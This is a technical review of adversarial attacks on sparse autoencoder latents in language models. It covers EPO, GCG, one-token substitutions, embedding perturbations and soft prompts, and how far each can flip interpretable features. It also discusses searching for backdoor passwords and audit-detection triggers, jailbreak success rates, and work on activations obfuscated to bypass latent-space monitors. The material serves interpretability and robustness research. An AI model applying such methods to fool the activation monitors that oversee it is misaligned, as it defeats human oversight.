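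The right $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the activation and on how fluent the text needs to be, which the attacker may not know in advance. EPO therefore keeps a population of prompts, each in a slot with its own $\lambda$. Thompson and colleagues used eight values between 0.1 and 10. In each iteration, EPO makes 32 variants of every prompt by GCG-style swaps, then fills each slot with the variant that scores best under that slot's $\lambda$, whichever prompt it came from. The same variant may fill several slots.

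The search returns a set of texts along a frontier between activation and fluency. No text it found beats a frontier text on both, so the user can choose a compromise after the run. Passages of 12 tokens from ordinary text have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1, and Thompson and colleagues consider anything below 6 to be reasonably normal text.

A run of 300 iterations tests 76,800 variants. With 12-token prompts, this took about 200 seconds on one GPU. Each latent needs its own run. Scanning a large body of text for strong activations takes a lot of compute, but one scan covers thousands of latents. Cardoso and colleagues report about 80 seconds per run for the methods they compared on the smaller Gemma 2 model. At that rate, one run for each of the 16,384 latents in a small SAE would take about 15 days on one GPU.

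EPO searches for the strongest activation it can find and was not designed to test robustness. It rewrites the whole prompt and applies a fluency penalty, whereas Li and colleagues limit the number of edits. If a latent represents French and EPO produces a French sentence, the latent has worked correctly, so the result counts as an attack only if a separate check shows that the concept is absent from the text. Thompson and colleagues tested EPO on neurons, output tokens and random directions in the residual stream, but not on SAE latents. According to Cardoso and colleagues, Shabalin and colleagues applied it to SAE latents in the smaller Gemma 2 model later in 2024.

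### Proposals from other models

*ContextBench* adds two variants of EPO that occasionally let another model change many tokens at once. In EPO-Assist, Graham and colleagues give GPT-4o the current population, ranked by activation, every 50 iterations. GPT-4o looks for patterns in the high-ranking texts and writes new texts, including grammatical paraphrases of the best ones. EPO adds these to the population and continues with gradient-guided swaps. GPT-4o never sees the latent's label or its usual examples, so it learns about the latent only from the search.

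EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a language model that fills in missing words from the context on both sides. Every 15 iterations, the method freezes the 25% of tokens on which the latent is most active, then freezes each remaining token with a probability of 25% to help preserve the grammatical structure. LLaDA rewrites the rest, which is about 20 tokens on average in the 36-token prompts that Graham and colleagues used.

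Freezing tokens by activation assumes that the tokens where the latent is active are also the ones that activate it. But attention lets a latent at one position respond to an earlier word, which LLaDA may then overwrite. EPO can recover if earlier versions of the text remain in the population or if later swaps restore the word.

Graham and colleagues describe the extra time as negligible. One EPO step took 1.05 seconds, a call to LLaDA 0.55 seconds and a call to GPT-4o 6.8 seconds. Over a run of 150 iterations, LLaDA would add about 5 seconds to 158, which is small, but three calls to GPT-4o would add about 20 seconds, or 13%.

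### Where the search breaks

A single-token search stops at a local optimum, a text that none of the swaps it tries improves, even if a much better text exists a few tokens away. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on the same neuron in Pythia-12B, changing only the random starting text. The highest activation in a run varied from 2.4 to 10.2, and the best activation among texts with a cross-entropy below 5 ranged from 0 to 8.6. A single failed run is therefore poor evidence that a latent is robust, because another starting text might have succeeded. Anyone can verify a successful run by feeding the text to the model and checking the latent.

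EPO partly addresses this by drawing a random $\lambda$ every 30 iterations, keeping only the prompt that scores best under it, and rebuilding the population from that prompt. The frontier gets worse at first, but is typically better along its whole length within 10 iterations. Cardoso and colleagues also found that the starting text strongly affected whether GCG succeeded. Their method, ADAPT, builds several starting texts by repeatedly adding words that the model considers likely and keeping the best results. It then optimises them in separate groups, so that one early success does not displace all the alternatives. Half of its later swaps use gradients, and the other half come from the model's next-word predictions.

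Goals that require changing several tokens together are harder to reach. Suppose a latent responds to "New York" and the text contains "old town". Changing "old" to "New" lowers the pre-activation by 0.2, and changing "town" to "York" lowers it by 0.1, but making both changes raises it by 3.0. A search that tries one swap at a time and accepts only improvements rejects each swap and never tries the pair. The gradient can't be used to find the pair either, because the first-order estimate for two swaps is the sum of their separate scores and leaves out any interaction between them.

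Testing pairs directly takes a lot of compute. With 15 positions and 300 shortlisted tokens at each, there are 4,500 single swaps but about 9.5 million pairs. The fluency term creates the same difficulty for words made of two tokens. Thompson and colleagues point out that swapping either token alone can turn the word into nonsense, which lowers fluency and may not increase activation.

Graham and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which the model's behaviour gives no sign of progress until every token is in place. They trained models to answer questions wrongly whenever a password appeared, then searched for the password by optimising the model's outputs. EPO found one-token passwords in 5.1% of attempts and never found two- or three-token passwords.

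A latent usually gives a better signal, because its pre-activation can rise before it becomes active. In a related experiment, Graham and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect a broad trigger, text suggesting that someone was auditing the model. Optimising text for the model's outputs had failed to find this trigger, but optimising it for the probe's direction in the model's activations produced texts that caused wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. However, they needed examples of the trigger to train the probe.

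The proposals from GPT-4o and LLaDA can change several tokens together in ways that no sequence of improving swaps would reach. They work best when a language model would naturally write the missing combination, which is plausible for "New York" but much less so for an arbitrary password. Graham and colleagues report that EPO still often gets stuck, even with random restarts. Li and colleagues' attacks change only one token, so they avoid the problem of combinations but cannot show how much further two or three well-chosen tokens would move the latents.

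## What token substitutions have done to latents

The most detailed measurements of token substitution attacks on latents come from Li and colleagues, whose final paper appeared at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026. They attacked two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B (with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents), two on Gemma 2 9B (about 16,000 and 131,000) and one on Llama 3 8B (about 131,000). The Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU and the Llama one uses TopK. The inputs came from four datasets: news headlines, sentences from film reviews, generated sentences about art, and requests that a model should refuse. Each dataset supplied 200 pairs, each with an input to attack and an unrelated target text.

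They appended a short prompt to every input and read the latents at its last token. Each result is an average over the $n+1$ attacks on an input of $n$ tokens, including those at positions where no swap achieves much. A real attacker would keep only the best position, so the averages understate what one well-placed token can do. The printed examples all come from successful attacks, so they make the attacks look more effective than they are.

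### Changing all the latents at once

In the untargeted attacks, replacing a single token left only about 20% to 30% of the original input's most active latents in place. For example, replacing "Depot" with "UITableView" in the headline "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" cut the overlap with the original latents to 23.8%. In the targeted attacks, replacing a single token nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text. Changing "sales" to "defenses" in the earlier example, "Federated sales decline in August", raised the overlap with "Legendary double for El Guerrouj", a headline about a runner, from 27.1% to 61.3%. Li and colleagues suggest that untargeted attacks work better because suppressing the dominant latents is easier than activating a particular new set.

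Both headlines lost part of their meaning in the swap. A headline that no longer names Office Depot, a chain of shops, should lose latents for shops or companies. Lost meaning explains other examples less well. In the review sentence "blanchett 's performance confirms her power once again", replacing "again" with "adaptiveStyles", a name from programming, leaves the praise intact, yet only 18.3% of the top latents remained. In a sentence about a sculptor, replacing "reconsider" with another programming name, "IBarButtonItem", raised the overlap with the El Guerrouj headline from 28.0% to 54.5%. That headline is about running, which has nothing to do with programming, so shared subject matter can't explain the rise. Perhaps some of the shared latents respond to rare names, which both texts now contain.

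### Replaced and appended tokens

Li and colleagues reported the two kinds of edit separately for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B in the first version of their paper, from May 2025, but pooled them in the final version. The table gives the separate results on 300 pairs of news headlines, with one token changed in each attack.

| Result | Llama, replaced | Llama, appended | Gemma, replaced | Gemma, appended |
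|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap left with the original (untargeted) | 22.2% | 17.6% | 26.4% | 14.5% |
| Relative rise in overlap with the target | 26.3% | 64.5% | 24.8% | 56.2% |
| Success in activating a latent (targeted) | 57.3% | 60.4% | 64.0% | 62.7% |
| Success in deactivating a latent (targeted) | 88.1% | 95.4% | 92.2% | 83.8% |
| Success in activating a latent (untargeted) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
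| Success in deactivating a latent (untargeted) | 27.9% | 24.0% | 29.3% | 28.1% |

The headline pairs started at an average overlap of 33.4%. Replacing a token raised it to about 42%, and appending one raised it to between 52% and 55%. Li and colleagues read the latents at the end of a prompt that comes right after the appended token, and they think recent tokens influence the residual stream more.

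A rise from 33% to 42% is an increase of about a quarter, well short of doubling. Pooling does not explain the higher final figure, because only one in $n+1$ attacks on an input appends a token. The final version also uses more data and excludes pairs with a high starting overlap. A lower starting overlap makes the same gain in points a larger relative increase, which may account for part of the difference, but confirming this would require rerunning both set-ups. For a single replaced token, the published evidence is consistent with anything from a rise of about a quarter to nearly a doubling.

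Appended tokens can also raise the overlap simply because they relate to the target's topic. In one example from the first version, the original sentence is about Islamic architecture and the target is about autonomous vehicles. The search could add three tokens and found "UAV AMC algorithms". A text that ends by mentioning drones and algorithms should activate some of the same latents as a text about autonomous vehicles.

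### Flipping single latents

In targeted attacks on single latents, Li and colleagues flipped over 60% of the latents they chose, and about 90% when the aim was to deactivate them. The swaps often look arbitrary. Replacing "to" with "mycelium" in "Colgate to cut workforce" moved one latent from rank 4 to rank 1,247. Replacing "Percent" with "Explanation" in "Philippine Shares End Up 0.7 Percent" moved another from rank 8 to rank 3,006.

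Untargeted attacks on single latents did much worse. They never activated the latents with the lowest values, many of which are probably dead, and in the first version they deactivated only 23% to 34% of those with the highest. Li and colleagues think that some of the latents with the highest values are active on almost every input. A likely reason is the appended prompt, which is the same for every text. Latents that respond to it are among the most active on every input, and swapping tokens in the text before it doesn't remove it. The targeted attacks avoid such latents because they deactivate only latents that are inactive on the target text.

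These attacks targeted whichever latents the datasets activated, with no check on the quality of their labels. To test latents with clear meanings, Li and colleagues picked two from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue, and attacked the sentences that activated them most. They measured each latent at the words where it normally activates and appended no prompt. One latent activates on words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". In a sentence about a man who hurled a radio against a post, replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" ten words before "hurled" switched the latent off at "hurled", though the sentence still described the same throw. These are the clearest failures in the paper, because the text that the latent should detect is unchanged. But Li and colleagues report only six such attacks on two latents and give no success rate, so the paper doesn't show how common such failures are.

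### Depth and transfer

Li and colleagues also attacked SAEs at several depths by appending tokens to the sentences about art. The middle columns give the overlap with the target before and after a targeted attack, and the last column gives the overlap with the original after an untargeted attack.

| Model and layer | Target, before | Target, after | Original, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, layer 10 | 41.7% | 57.9% | 18.3% |
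| Llama 3 8B, layer 20 | 32.4% | 56.5% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 30 | 21.4% | 51.8% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 10 | 47.2% | 64.8% | 21.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 36.1% | 57.9% | 17.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 30 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 14.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 40 | 15.7% | 39.1% | 6.3% |

Untargeted attacks removed more latents at deeper layers. Targeted attacks reached a lower overlap at deeper layers, where unrelated texts also share fewer latents to begin with. Li and colleagues read the lower overlap as a slight loss of effectiveness, but the gain in overlap from the attack grew with depth on Llama, from 16 to 30 percentage points, and stayed between 18 and 23 points on Gemma. In the final version, they found the same two trends with one-token attacks on a different dataset.

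They also tested whether a text optimised against one model affects another, using only the overlap measure because individual latents don't correspond between models. Replacing a token removed 84.6% of the top latents on Llama, but 44.3% when they ran the same text through Gemma. From Gemma to Llama, the effect fell from 79.8% to 40.9%. After transfer, a targeted swap raised the overlap by only 16% to 19% in relative terms, which on Gemma is an increase from 30% to about 35%.

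Li and colleagues conclude that the attacks still work after transfer. Their evidence is weak without a comparison to ordinary edits, because almost any change to a text changes some latents in every model. Their later tests on synonyms provide a rough comparison.

### What ordinary edits do

For the final version, Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write 50 variants of each input, each with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, 66% to 73% of the top latents survived, depending on the SAE. Hence a harmless synonym removes about 30 points of overlap and an adversarial token removes 70 to 80. A transferred token removes 41 to 44, not much more than a synonym does. (The transfer results come from the first version and a single dataset, so this is only an approximate comparison.)

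The synonyms never flipped any of the single latents selected for the untargeted attacks, while the adversarial tokens deactivated roughly 30% of them on Llama and the larger Gemma model. In this setting, the search clearly does something that ordinary rewording does not. However, many of these latents may be active on every input and therefore hard to deactivate. Li and colleagues did not test synonyms in the targeted attacks, which produced the success rates of 60% and 90%, so the share of those flips that a synonym would also cause is unknown.

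Results from Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, may explain why a synonym removes almost a third of the top latents but flips none of the selected ones. They measured how often the latents of TopK SAEs stay active when someone paraphrases the text. On GPT-2, paraphrasing switched off 94.1% of the latents closest to the TopK cutoff but only 0.6% of those furthest above it. The most active latents survive because they are far above the cutoff. Rarely active latents were switched off most often. The share that survived a paraphrase fell from 64.5% to 49.7% as $k$ rose from 32 to 128, although a larger $k$ also gave a more accurate reconstruction.

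Li and colleagues found similar losses on their JumpReLU SAEs, which don't limit how many latents can be active. But concept overlap itself counts only the $k$ most active latents, so some of the measured fragility comes from latents that fall just below rank $k$ and hardly matter for interpreting the text.

Neither version of the paper includes a random-token control, which would help to interpret the results. Many successful swaps insert names from programming into ordinary prose, and a random token of this kind might remove a large share of the top latents without any search. Synonyms can't test this because, unlike most tokens, they fit the sentence. If random tokens reduced the overlap to 40%, the search would account only for the further drop to between 20% and 30%.

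The second control concerns the number of attempts. The attacker keeps the best of up to 2,000 candidates, whereas the synonym figure is an average over 50 variants. The best of many attempts beats the average even if both kinds of edit are equally strong. Comparing the adversarial token with the most damaging of the 50 synonym variants would be fairer.

### Whether the model changed too

The conclusion that SAEs are fragile also depends on whether the attacks changed how the model interprets the text. In the first version, Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to compare the model's summaries of the original and attacked texts. It classified 93% to 100% of pairs as having no notable change of topic, depending on the model, dataset and type of edit. Its classifications matched the researchers' own labels on 98 of 100 pairs.

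In one example, the attack appended "differential geometryDegrees" to a sentence about a statue of a civil rights activist, and Gemma then summarised the sentence as being about the differential geometry of curves and surfaces. It was correct for the latents to change here, because the model's interpretation of the text had changed.

The final version replaced the GPT judge with the linear probes described earlier, whose miss rates rose by at most 4.5 percentage points under the attack. A probe for business news could still classify "Office UITableView Sees Profit Below Views" correctly because the word "profit" remains, while latents for shops correctly switch off. It would be useful to train the same probes on the latents. If their miss rates also rose only slightly, the full latent code would still encode the topic, and the failure would lie in reading individual latents or top-$k$ lists.

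Li and colleagues softened their conclusion between versions. In 2025 they wrote that SAE representations "may be ill-suited" to monitoring and oversight. In 2026 they added that this holds without further denoising or postprocessing, and that their findings are not a verdict against SAEs. The evidence supports the claim that one well-chosen token can usually switch a live latent and rearrange the list of top latents much more than a synonym does. It doesn't support treating the full drop from 100% to between 20% and 30% as error, because part of the drop follows real changes in the text and part would occur under harmless rewording.

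### Driving latents to extreme values

Li and colleagues asked how little text an attacker must change, while Graham and colleagues asked how strongly a readable text can activate a chosen latent when the search can rewrite much more of it. For *ContextBench*, Graham and colleagues picked 205 latents by hand from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The latents vary in how often they activate, whether they respond to one word or many, and whether they activate on a single token or a whole passage. They left out latents active on more than 2% of tokens or on fewer than 0.001%, and the lower limit excludes most dead latents. The detailed results cover the 102 latents from Gemma.

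To compare latents with different scales, they divided each activation by that latent's highest recorded activation on ordinary text. They kept only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, the range they observed in human writing. Human ratings of fluency agreed closely with cross-entropy on a subset of the texts.

The table compares the searches from the previous section with each latent's strongest examples from ordinary text and with text from GPT-4o, the black-box baseline. GPT-4o received those examples and the latent's label. The last four columns give the percentage of latents on which the row's method produced a higher activation than the column's method.

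| Method | Latents with a text in range | Mean activation | Beats EPO | Beats GCG | Beats GPT-4o | Beats ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 101 | 3.11 | – | 92% | 97% | 96% |
| EPO-Assist | 101 | 3.56 | 57% | 94% | 99% | 95% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 101 | 3.79 | 60% | 92% | 99% | 97% |
| GCG | 80 | 2.11 | 6% | – | 82% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 0.45 | 3% | 18% | – | 17% |
| Ordinary text | 99 | 0.85 | 4% | 31% | 81% | – |

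(GCG and GPT-4o produced no text in the fluency range for some latents, so the comparisons with them cover fewer latents.)

Gradient-based searches beat GPT-4o on most latents, and the EPO variants beat it on nearly all. The differences among the EPO variants are small. EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on 60% of latents (95% confidence interval 50.5% to 69.6%). The interval for EPO-Assist is 47.4% to 66.3%, so it may have no advantage over plain EPO.

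The fluency range puts GCG at a disadvantage because GCG doesn't optimise for fluency. Only 124 of its 306 texts fell within the range, covering 80 latents. The range doesn't explain the whole gap, because EPO also had the higher mean over all texts, at 3.33 against 2.18. But when Graham and colleagues optimised the average activation over the whole text instead of the peak, GCG beat EPO on 68% of latents.

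The mean activations need some caution. Ordinary text should never score above 1 on this scale, but one example scored 35, so the recorded maximum must be far too low for at least one latent. This doesn't affect the win rates, because both texts in a comparison are divided by the same maximum.

A text that activates a latent at three times its usual maximum may still be a valid example of the latent's concept. One latent seemed to respond to recent celebrities, but EPO found stronger activations with famous people from the past, which suggests that the label was too narrow. Another mostly responded to the number "1" but had a misleading label, and GPT-4o, which relied on the label, did badly. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) similarly reports that language models wrote texts that were less likely to activate a latent when they received its automated description along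 with the examples. Graham and colleagues did not check whether the concept was absent from the winning texts, so their results show how strongly a search can activate a latent but provide little evidence of how often it activates when its concept is absent.

### Attacks without a search, and newer models

Some latents can be activated without a gradient search. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied latents that other researchers would have labelled as reasoning latents because they are much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They took the 100 best candidates for each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each latent into text without reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the candidates, depending on the combination.

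For the remaining candidate latents, a language model wrote texts that contained no reasoning but still activated the latents, and paraphrased reasoning in ways that did not activate them. Ma and colleagues found no latent that passed all their tests.

Their test is easier for the attacker than the one-token attack. They scored each text by the latent's highest value at any position, so a latent that detects "wait" counts as activated once "wait" is inserted. Li and colleagues read the latents after the appended prompt, where a swap can affect them only through attention. A latent that detects "wait" is also responding correctly when the word appears, and the mistake is labeling it a reasoning latent. For anyone who relies on that label, the result is still the same as a successful attack.

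As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the one-token search on newer models or dictionaries. The closest work, Karne (2026), *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, has no adversary. It compared the latents active on 300 sentences with those active on their paraphrases, using Gemma 3 27B and the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs. The Jaccard index averaged 0.63 over all layers. If the two lists of active latents are equally long, this corresponds to a concept overlap of about 77%, slightly more than remained after a single synonym substitution on the older SAEs. An English sentence and an unrelated Russian one had an index of 0.13, or an overlap of about 23%.

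The overlap between paraphrases stayed roughly flat with depth. If the same holds for the older models, greater sensitivity to rewording alone does not explain why untargeted attacks were stronger at deeper layers. But Karne read the latents at the last token of the sentence, without an appended prompt, and chose SAEs with only 10 to 20 active latents per token on average. Losing a single latent therefore lowers the overlap by 5 to 10 points, so repeating the attack on these SAEs would require separate baselines for synonyms and random tokens.

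## Optimising a continuous perturbation of the embeddings

An attacker who adds a vector $\delta$ to the embeddings can make the change as small as they like, which is impossible with token swaps. Li and colleagues name variable step sizes as an advantage of attacking the input, but their own one-token edits have only one step size. The standard method for embeddings is projected gradient descent (PGD), which researchers borrowed from attacks on image classifiers.

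### One step of the attack

Let $E$ be the matrix that holds the embeddings of an $n$-token text, one row per token. The perturbation $\delta$ has the same shape and starts at zero or at a small random value. PGD then repeats five steps:

1. Run the model on $E + \delta$ up to the layer that the SAE reads, and apply the encoder to get the pre-activations.
2. Compute the surrogate loss $J$, which can be the same one that a token search uses.
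3. Backpropagate $J$ to $\delta$, leaving the weights of the model and the SAE unchanged.
4. Move $\delta$ a small distance in the direction that raises $J$.
5. If $\delta$ now exceeds its limit, project it back to the nearest allowed value.

When the limit $\epsilon$ applies to the length of $\delta$, steps 4 and 5 are

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\left(\delta + \alpha \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\right), \qquad \Pi_\epsilon(\delta) = \delta \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\epsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\right)$$

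where $g$ is the gradient of $J$ with respect to $\delta$ and $\alpha$ is the step size. To lower $J$ instead, the attacker subtracts the step.

PGD moves only a short distance before computing a new gradient, so unlike a token search, it needs no shortlist or batch of candidate texts. The forward pass in step 1 also gives the latent's actual value, so the attacker can run the on/off test at every iteration and keep the best $\delta$.

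Stevinson and colleagues used 50 steps of size $\epsilon/4$ and 5 restarts in their experiments on small networks and image classifiers, or 250 forward and 250 backward passes. If the same settings worked on a language model, and a backward pass took twice the compute of a forward pass, an attack on one latent would take the equivalent of 750 forward passes. By comparison, Li and colleagues' search for one latent tests up to 16,000 candidates on a 15-token input.

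The attacker also has to choose which tokens to perturb. The residual stream carries each token's embedding forward, so a perturbation at the token where the attacker reads the latent reaches the encoder directly as well as through the layers. If the embeddings are not rescaled, this direct path changes the pre-activation by $w_t^\top \delta_i$, which can be as large as $\epsilon \|w_t\|$. A perturbation at an earlier token can reach the encoder only through attention.

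An attacker who perturbs the last token of the appended prompt is partly editing the activation directly, so success there provides little evidence about how the latent responds to the sentence. Perturbing only the sentence's tokens avoids this problem and is closer to the edits that Li and colleagues allow.

### A latent in two dimensions

Imagine a model whose embeddings have two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and whose layers pass them to the SAE unchanged. One latent has the pre-activation $3x + 4y - 3.5$ and is active when this is above zero. The vocabulary has three tokens:

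| Token | Embedding | Pre-activation | Distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | −0.5 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | +0.5 | 1.41 |
| D | (0.5, −0.5) | −4 | 0.71 |

The text contains token A, so the latent is inactive. The gradient of the pre-activation is $g = (3, 4)$ everywhere, with length 5, so moving the embedding a distance $r$ along $g$ raises the pre-activation by $5r$. No other movement $\delta$ of length $r$ raises it as much, because $\delta \cdot g$ is at most $\|\delta\| \|g\|$, with equality only when $\delta$ points along $g$. Stevinson and colleagues use this argument to derive the best attack on a linear network.

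The pre-activation has to rise by 0.5, so a shift of 0.1 brings it exactly to the threshold, and any longer shift along the gradient activates the latent. With a limit of 0.15 and a step size of 0.06, PGD takes three steps to reach the limit:

| Step | Length of $\delta$ before projection | $\delta$ after projection | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | (0.036, 0.048) | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.12 | (0.072, 0.096) | +0.1 |
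| 3 | 0.18 | (0.09, 0.12) | +0.25 |

An attacker who can only swap tokens has to choose B, the one token that activates the latent. B is 1.41 away, more than nine times the length of the shift in the table. D is half as far away, but it lowers the pre-activation to −4.

The perturbed embedding, (1.09, 0.12), does not match any token's embedding. The nearest token is still A, so rounding to the nearest token undoes the attack. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports the same kind of loss of effect for an embedding optimised on a real model.

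The gap between the two attacks depends on where the token embeddings lie. If the vocabulary also had a token at (1.1, 0.1), swapping A for it would move the embedding by only 0.14 and activate the latent, with a pre-activation of 0.2. The threshold matters too. Under JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3, the pre-activation would have to rise by 0.8, which takes a shift of 0.16, so the attack with a limit of 0.15 would fail.

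### Limits on length and on single coordinates

Attackers usually limit either the L2 norm of $\delta$ (its length) or its L-infinity norm (the size of its largest coordinate). The choice of norm changes both the step and the projection. The last row gives the toy latent's pre-activation after the best attack.

| | L2 limit | L-infinity limit |
|---|---|---|
| Step direction | The gradient divided by its length | The sign (+1 or −1) of each coordinate of the gradient |
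| Projection | Shrink $\delta$ to length $\epsilon$ | Clip each coordinate to between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ |
| Largest gain if the pre-activation is linear | $\epsilon$ times the gradient's length | $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates |
| Toy latent, with a limit of 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The same limit allows a much larger change under the L-infinity norm than under the L2 norm. In the toy case, the L-infinity attack moves both coordinates by 0.15, a shift of length 0.21, and a limit of just over 0.07 is enough to activate the latent. In $d$ dimensions, an L-infinity limit of $\epsilon$ allows perturbations of length up to $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. For the smaller Gemma 2 model, with 2,304 dimensions, this is 48 times the length that an L2 limit of $\epsilon$ allows.

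The L-infinity norm suits images because all pixels have the same range and a person won't notice a tiny change in each one. Embedding coordinates have no such shared meaning. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* raises a related concern about hidden activations, where each neuron may have its own distribution of values. The paper also tests a distance that adjusts for this but reports no clear difference in results.

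As a second constraint, they clipped the perturbed activations to the range of the unperturbed ones in the same batch, which keeps the attack out of regions that the model never uses. Coordinates in the toy vocabulary run from −0.5 to 1, so clipping would move the perturbed embedding from (1.09, 0.12) to (1, 0.12) and lower the pre-activation to −0.02. The attacker can still succeed by moving only along $y$, since a shift of (0, 0.15) stays within the range and gives a pre-activation of 0.1.

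### Limits per token and for the whole text

The limit on the perturbation's size can apply to each token separately or to the whole text. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) limits the size of the vector added to each token's embedding. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension* (2022), on models that read program code, instead limits the Frobenius norm of the whole perturbation (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

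Limiting each token's perturbation to length $\epsilon$ allows a total perturbation of length $4\epsilon$ on a 16-token text. If the gradient is equally long at every token, and the pre-activation is roughly linear over such short distances, the attacker can change the pre-activation four times as much as with a total limit of $\epsilon$. This advantage grows with the length of the text, so latents may look more fragile on long inputs under a per-token limit only because the total perturbation can be larger.

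A one-token substitution differs from both, since it changes only one embedding but can change it by any distance. To compare the attacks fairly, one could perturb a single token's embedding and repeat the attack at each position, as Li and colleagues do with their swaps. If an attack perturbs all the embeddings at once, part of its advantage would come from the number of positions it can change.

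### What a norm means

Whether a limit of 0.1 is large or small depends on how far apart the vocabulary's embeddings are. Multiplying every embedding in the toy case by 48 and dividing the latent's two weights by 48 leaves every token's pre-activation unchanged, but it raises the shift the attacker needs to reach the threshold from 0.1 to 4.8.

Gemma multiplies every embedding by the square root of its dimension before the first layer, a factor of 48 in the smaller Gemma 2 model and about 60 in the 9-billion-parameter one. In the smaller model, an attacker who limits $\delta$ to 0.1 can change the first layer's input by up to 4.8 if they add $\delta$ before this multiplication, but by at most 0.1 if they add it afterwards. A published limit for Gemma is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say whether they add the perturbation before or after the multiplication.

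It helps to express the limit relative to the embeddings, for instance as a share of their average length. The average length in the toy vocabulary is 0.90, so a limit of 10% would allow a shift of 0.09. That would leave the latent just above its threshold, which it reaches at a shift of 0.1.

The distance to other tokens' embeddings is more useful than the embedding's length for comparing a perturbation with a token substitution. Two perpendicular embeddings of equal length are about 1.41 lengths apart, so a perturbation limited to 10% of that length would cover at most about 7% of the distance between them. Real embeddings need not be perpendicular, and some tokens have much closer neighbours than others, so one would have to measure the distances in each model's embedding table.

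A perturbed embedding remains closest to its own token as long as $\delta$ is shorter than half the distance to the nearest other token. In the toy case this limit is 0.35 for A, so the successful shift of 0.15 is well within it. But staying closest to A does not guarantee that the model still processes the input as A. People cannot read a perturbed embedding and judge its meaning, so researchers have to check whether the meaning has survived using the model's outputs or probes of its activations.

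### Free vectors added to the prompt

Some attackers leave the existing embeddings unchanged and add extra vectors to the input, with no limit on their size. The idea comes from soft prompts, which adapt a model to a task without changing its weights. According to *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (2022), Lester and colleagues introduced soft prompts in 2021 by placing a sequence of vectors before the text and learning their values from training data. The vectors bypass the embedding table, so they need not match any token.

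Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, used free vectors to probe the safety training of openly released models and to test whether models still held information that they had supposedly unlearned. They set no limit on the vectors' size because they wanted to see the worst-case behaviour. Of the four variants of gradient descent they tried, steps along the sign of the gradient were the most stable. They optimised some perturbations for a single input and others across a set of inputs. For an SAE latent, a shared perturbation would test whether the same few vectors can activate the latent on any input.

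Free vectors provide poor evidence about a latent's robustness. The attack may have supplied the latent's concept through a vector that resembles the embedding of a relevant word, just as EPO may supply it when generating text from scratch. Even if the vector resembles no word, the attack shows only that some input activates the latent, which is true of every live latent. A bounded perturbation of the original tokens tests whether the latent changes while the input stays close to a particular text.

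### From adversarial training to later work

Before 2024, researchers mostly perturbed the embeddings of smaller models such as BERT, usually to make the models more robust by training them on the perturbed inputs. They continued to train larger models this way because searching for tokens during training takes so much compute. According to *MIXAT* (2025), training a 7-billion-parameter model against GCG took more than 100 GPU-hours.

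Latent adversarial training applies the same bounded attack to a hidden layer. Researchers had tried it on image models since 2018, and *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* extended it in 2024 to language models of up to 7 billion parameters. One of its experiments perturbed layer 3 of a 24-layer text classifier. The paper notes that real inputs cannot produce every hidden state, but accepts this because the goal is to train models against failures nobody has foreseen, not to imitate an attacker who can edit hidden states. Fort found in 2023 that language models can be very sensitive to such perturbations.

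*MIXAT* reports that training the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr against embedding perturbations cut the jailbreak success rate of GCG, a token search, from 85% to 5%. The success rate of attacks that reworded the request fell less, from 87.5% to 40%. This suggests that small embedding perturbations exploit some of the same weaknesses as a token search but miss many of those that rewording can exploit. These results concern the model's outputs, though, and SAE latents might behave differently.

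### Evidence on SAE latents

As of October 2026, no published study appears to report how many latents flip in a language model when an attacker perturbs the embeddings within a stated limit. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) includes a case study on whether interpretations of SAE latents survive an adversary, but it is mainly about monitoring, and other evidence is indirect.

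The closest measurement comes from images. In an appendix, Stevinson and colleagues applied PGD to the pixels of images for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, with an L-infinity limit of 0.02. They collected 10,000 pairs of an original image and a successfully attacked version, and compared them using SAEs with 49,152 latents. They then replaced the model's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how often the model still classified the image correctly:

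| Image | No SAE | SAE at layer 2 | SAE at layer 5 | SAE at layer 8 | SAE at layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Attacked | 0% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 11% |
| With random noise | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 85% |

The SAE builds its reconstruction from the latents alone. Since the model still misclassified nearly all the attacked images from this reconstruction, the attack must have changed the latents enough to cause the errors. Random noise had almost no effect, so the damage depended on the direction of the perturbation and not just on the pixels having changed. At layer 11, the SAE corrected the classification of 11% of the attacked images but also caused the model to misclassify 14% of the original ones.

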